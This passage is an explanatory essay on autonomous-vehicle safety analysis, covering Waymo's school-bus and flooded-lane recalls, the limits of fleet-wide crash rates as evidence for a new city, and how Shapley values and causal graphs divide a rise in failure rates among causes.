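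Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and all affected cars had new software by 17 November. The company counted 12 citations and no collisions, and recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo had clearly foreseen school buses, but not this interaction between an old feature and a new one. The recall report does not state whether either feature was learned, or describe any change in the surroundings. The predictions reaching the old feature had changed, which resembles distribution shift inside the software, but Waymo's own release caused the change.

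The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in clear weather and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary and does not yet determine a probable cause. Still, the assistant's wrong answer is a different link in the causal chain from the one Waymo repaired. The assistant was part of the control loop, and the car had no effective check on the answer.

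On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation.

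### A flooded lane that the car detects

Waymo filed another recall in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop on faster roads after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. A car that enters standing water can lose control. In this chain of events, the perception works, but the response is unsafe because it is too weak for the speed of the road. The cars could detect such lanes, so someone had at least partly foreseen flooding.

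As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April. The permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. Waymo had in effect narrowed the operating domain, which is often the quickest response to a failed assumption.

None of these four records shows that distribution shift was the cause. A maker who responded to each by collecting more training data would have missed Uber's braking delay, Waymo's rule about obstruction and the remote assistant's mistake.

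### Accident rates and a new city

Companies often defend their systems by citing the accident rate of the whole fleet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats Waymo's own figures of 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes.

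Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA (2025). At that pace, the total would have passed 200 million by the autumn of 2026. That is enough to estimate how safe the cars are on average, compared with human drivers, in the places and conditions where they have driven, provided the human data cover similar roads. The average is weak evidence about safety in a city the fleet has just entered.

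Suppose human drivers have one injury crash with a pedestrian per million miles, an invented round number, and the fleet has one-twelfth of that. Two million miles a week across about 3,000 cars is roughly 650 miles per car. A hundred cars in a new city would then cover 65,000 miles a week. By the rule of three, the company could claim different things after different distances without such a crash:

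| Claim about the new city, at 95% confidence | Miles needed without a crash | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 3 million | 11 months |
| As good as the fleet's average elsewhere | 36 million | 11 years |

Even after 11 months, the first claim would hold only for the city's average weather. If 8% of the miles were in fog, that would be 240,000 miles, and the cars' crash rate in fog could still be more than 12 times the human rate.

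A high crash rate in the new city would also be hard to see in the fleet's overall rate. If the city accounts for 2% of the miles and has five times the usual crash rate, the fleet's rate rises by 8%, from about 8.3 to 9 crashes per 100 million miles. Random variation from one period to the next is much larger than this increase.

Crash rates also omit failures that have not yet hurt anyone. The 12 citations over school buses came within about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles of driving, and the pedestrian crash rate could not have revealed them. Counts of violations and near misses accumulate faster, but they depend on who is watching for them. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. The cars may behave worse in Austin, or drive more there, or pass more buses with cameras that film offending vehicles. To compare the cities, analysts would need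 to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each.

### Changed inputs and changed outcomes

Once a company has measured a fall in performance, it can try to calculate how much of the fall each change explains. Suppose the maker of the invented brake starts selling cars on the foggy coast and at the same time fits a cheaper camera. The failure rate rises from 0.03% to 1.22% of encounters. Tests of both cameras give these rates:

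| | Clear air | Fog | Average with 1% fog | Average with 20% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 0.01% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.41% |
| New camera | 0.02% | 6% | 0.08% | 1.22% |

Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the shares of condition $i$ before and after the change, $r_i$ the old failure rate in that condition and $s_i$ the new one. The rise splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_i q_i s_i - \sum_i p_i r_i = \underbrace{\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,r_i}_{\text{changed inputs}} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i\,(s_i-r_i)}_{\text{changed outcomes}}$$

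The changed inputs account for 0.38 percentage points of the rise, the amount that more fog would have added with the old camera. The remaining 0.81 points come from higher failure rates within each kind of weather. Demographers use the same kind of calculation to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions.

The split depends on what the analysts call an input. In the calculation above, the input is the weather. If the input is the camera image, the new camera also changes the inputs, but the right answer for an image of a person is still "person". All 1.19 points then count as changed inputs rather than a changed relation between input and answer. Both descriptions are correct. Data scientists need the image-based one to decide whether old labels are still valid, and engineers need the weather-based one to decide whether to keep the new camera.

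The formula also requires an old failure rate, $r_i$, for every condition. Suppose sleet now accompanies 1% of encounters and the brake fails in 30% of those, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If nobody tested the old brake in sleet, analysts can't divide those points between the weather and the camera. They should report them separately as failures in conditions without an earlier record.

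### Sharing the rise among causes

The split above changed the weather first and the camera second. Reversing the order gives a very different answer:

| Order | Points due to fog | Points due to the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Fog first, then camera | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Camera first, then fog | 1.14 | 0.05 |
| **Average of both orders** | **0.76** | **0.43** |

The order matters because the new camera is much worse in fog, so each change makes the other more harmful. The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ causes, and let $v(S)$ be the failure rate when only the causes in $S$ have changed. The share of cause $j$ is

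$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This share is the average effect of adding cause $j$, taken over all possible orders of adding the causes. The shares add up to the total rise. Two causes with identical effects get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets a share of zero.

The calculation requires a failure rate for every combination of causes. Two causes have four combinations, but ten have 1,024, and some may never have occurred in service. For example, if every car on the coast has the new camera, there are no coastal records for the old one. The maker could estimate the old camera's coastal failure rate by reweighting its inland failure rates for more fog, but that assumes coastal fog is like inland fog. Fitting the two cameras at random to otherwise identical cars in both regions would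 give direct evidence.

The shares are also uncertain when failures are rare. Suppose the 0.08% for the new camera inland came from about 1,000 encounters with one failure. The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.47%. At that rate, fog's share would fall to about 0.57 points and the camera's would rise to about 0.63, making the camera the larger cause. The maker should calculate this range before deciding which team must account for the failures.

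### Other lists and other causal graphs

Even if the failure rates were known exactly, the shares would depend on how the analysts list the causes. Suppose the new camera consists of a new sensor and new image-processing software, which together raise the failure rates but have no effect on them separately. Listing the two separately gives three causes instead of two, and fog's share falls from 0.76 to 0.63 points, although the brake's behavior is unchanged. The sensor and the software get 0.28 each, or 0.56 together, compared with 0.43 for the camera as a single cause.

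Waymo's school bus recall is a similar case. The obstruction rule existed before the August release but had not caused this behaviour, and the new predictions would presumably have been harmless without it. An analyst who lists only what changed in August would attribute every violation to the new predictions, while one who also lists the old rule as a cause would split the violations equally between the two. Engineers who see only the first analysis might fix the predictions and leave in place a rule that can override a stop for a school bus.

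The shares also depend on the *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The figures of 0.76 and 0.43 assume that the fog and the camera changed independently. Suppose instead that the maker has always had a rule to fit this camera, which has a heated lens, wherever fog accompanies more than 10% of encounters. The graph then has an arrow from fog to camera. The rule has not changed, and only the amount of fog has, so a method that assigns blame to changed mechanisms gives fog all 1.19 points and the camera none:

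| Description of the causes | Fog | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate changes | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Fog, sensor and image processing | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Fog determines the choice of camera | 1.19 | 0 |

Analysts cannot tell from the failure data which graph is right, because all three rows fit the same failure rates. They have to find out how the maker chose the camera, for example by asking the people who ordered it. A CAST analysis can supply this information because it includes those people and their reasons.

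These shares don't measure the benefit of a repair. Refitting the old camera on the coast would lower the failure rate from 1.22% to 0.41%, a fall of 0.81 points, but the camera's share in the three rows ranges from zero to 0.56. An engineer deciding whether to replace the camera should compare the two failure rates.
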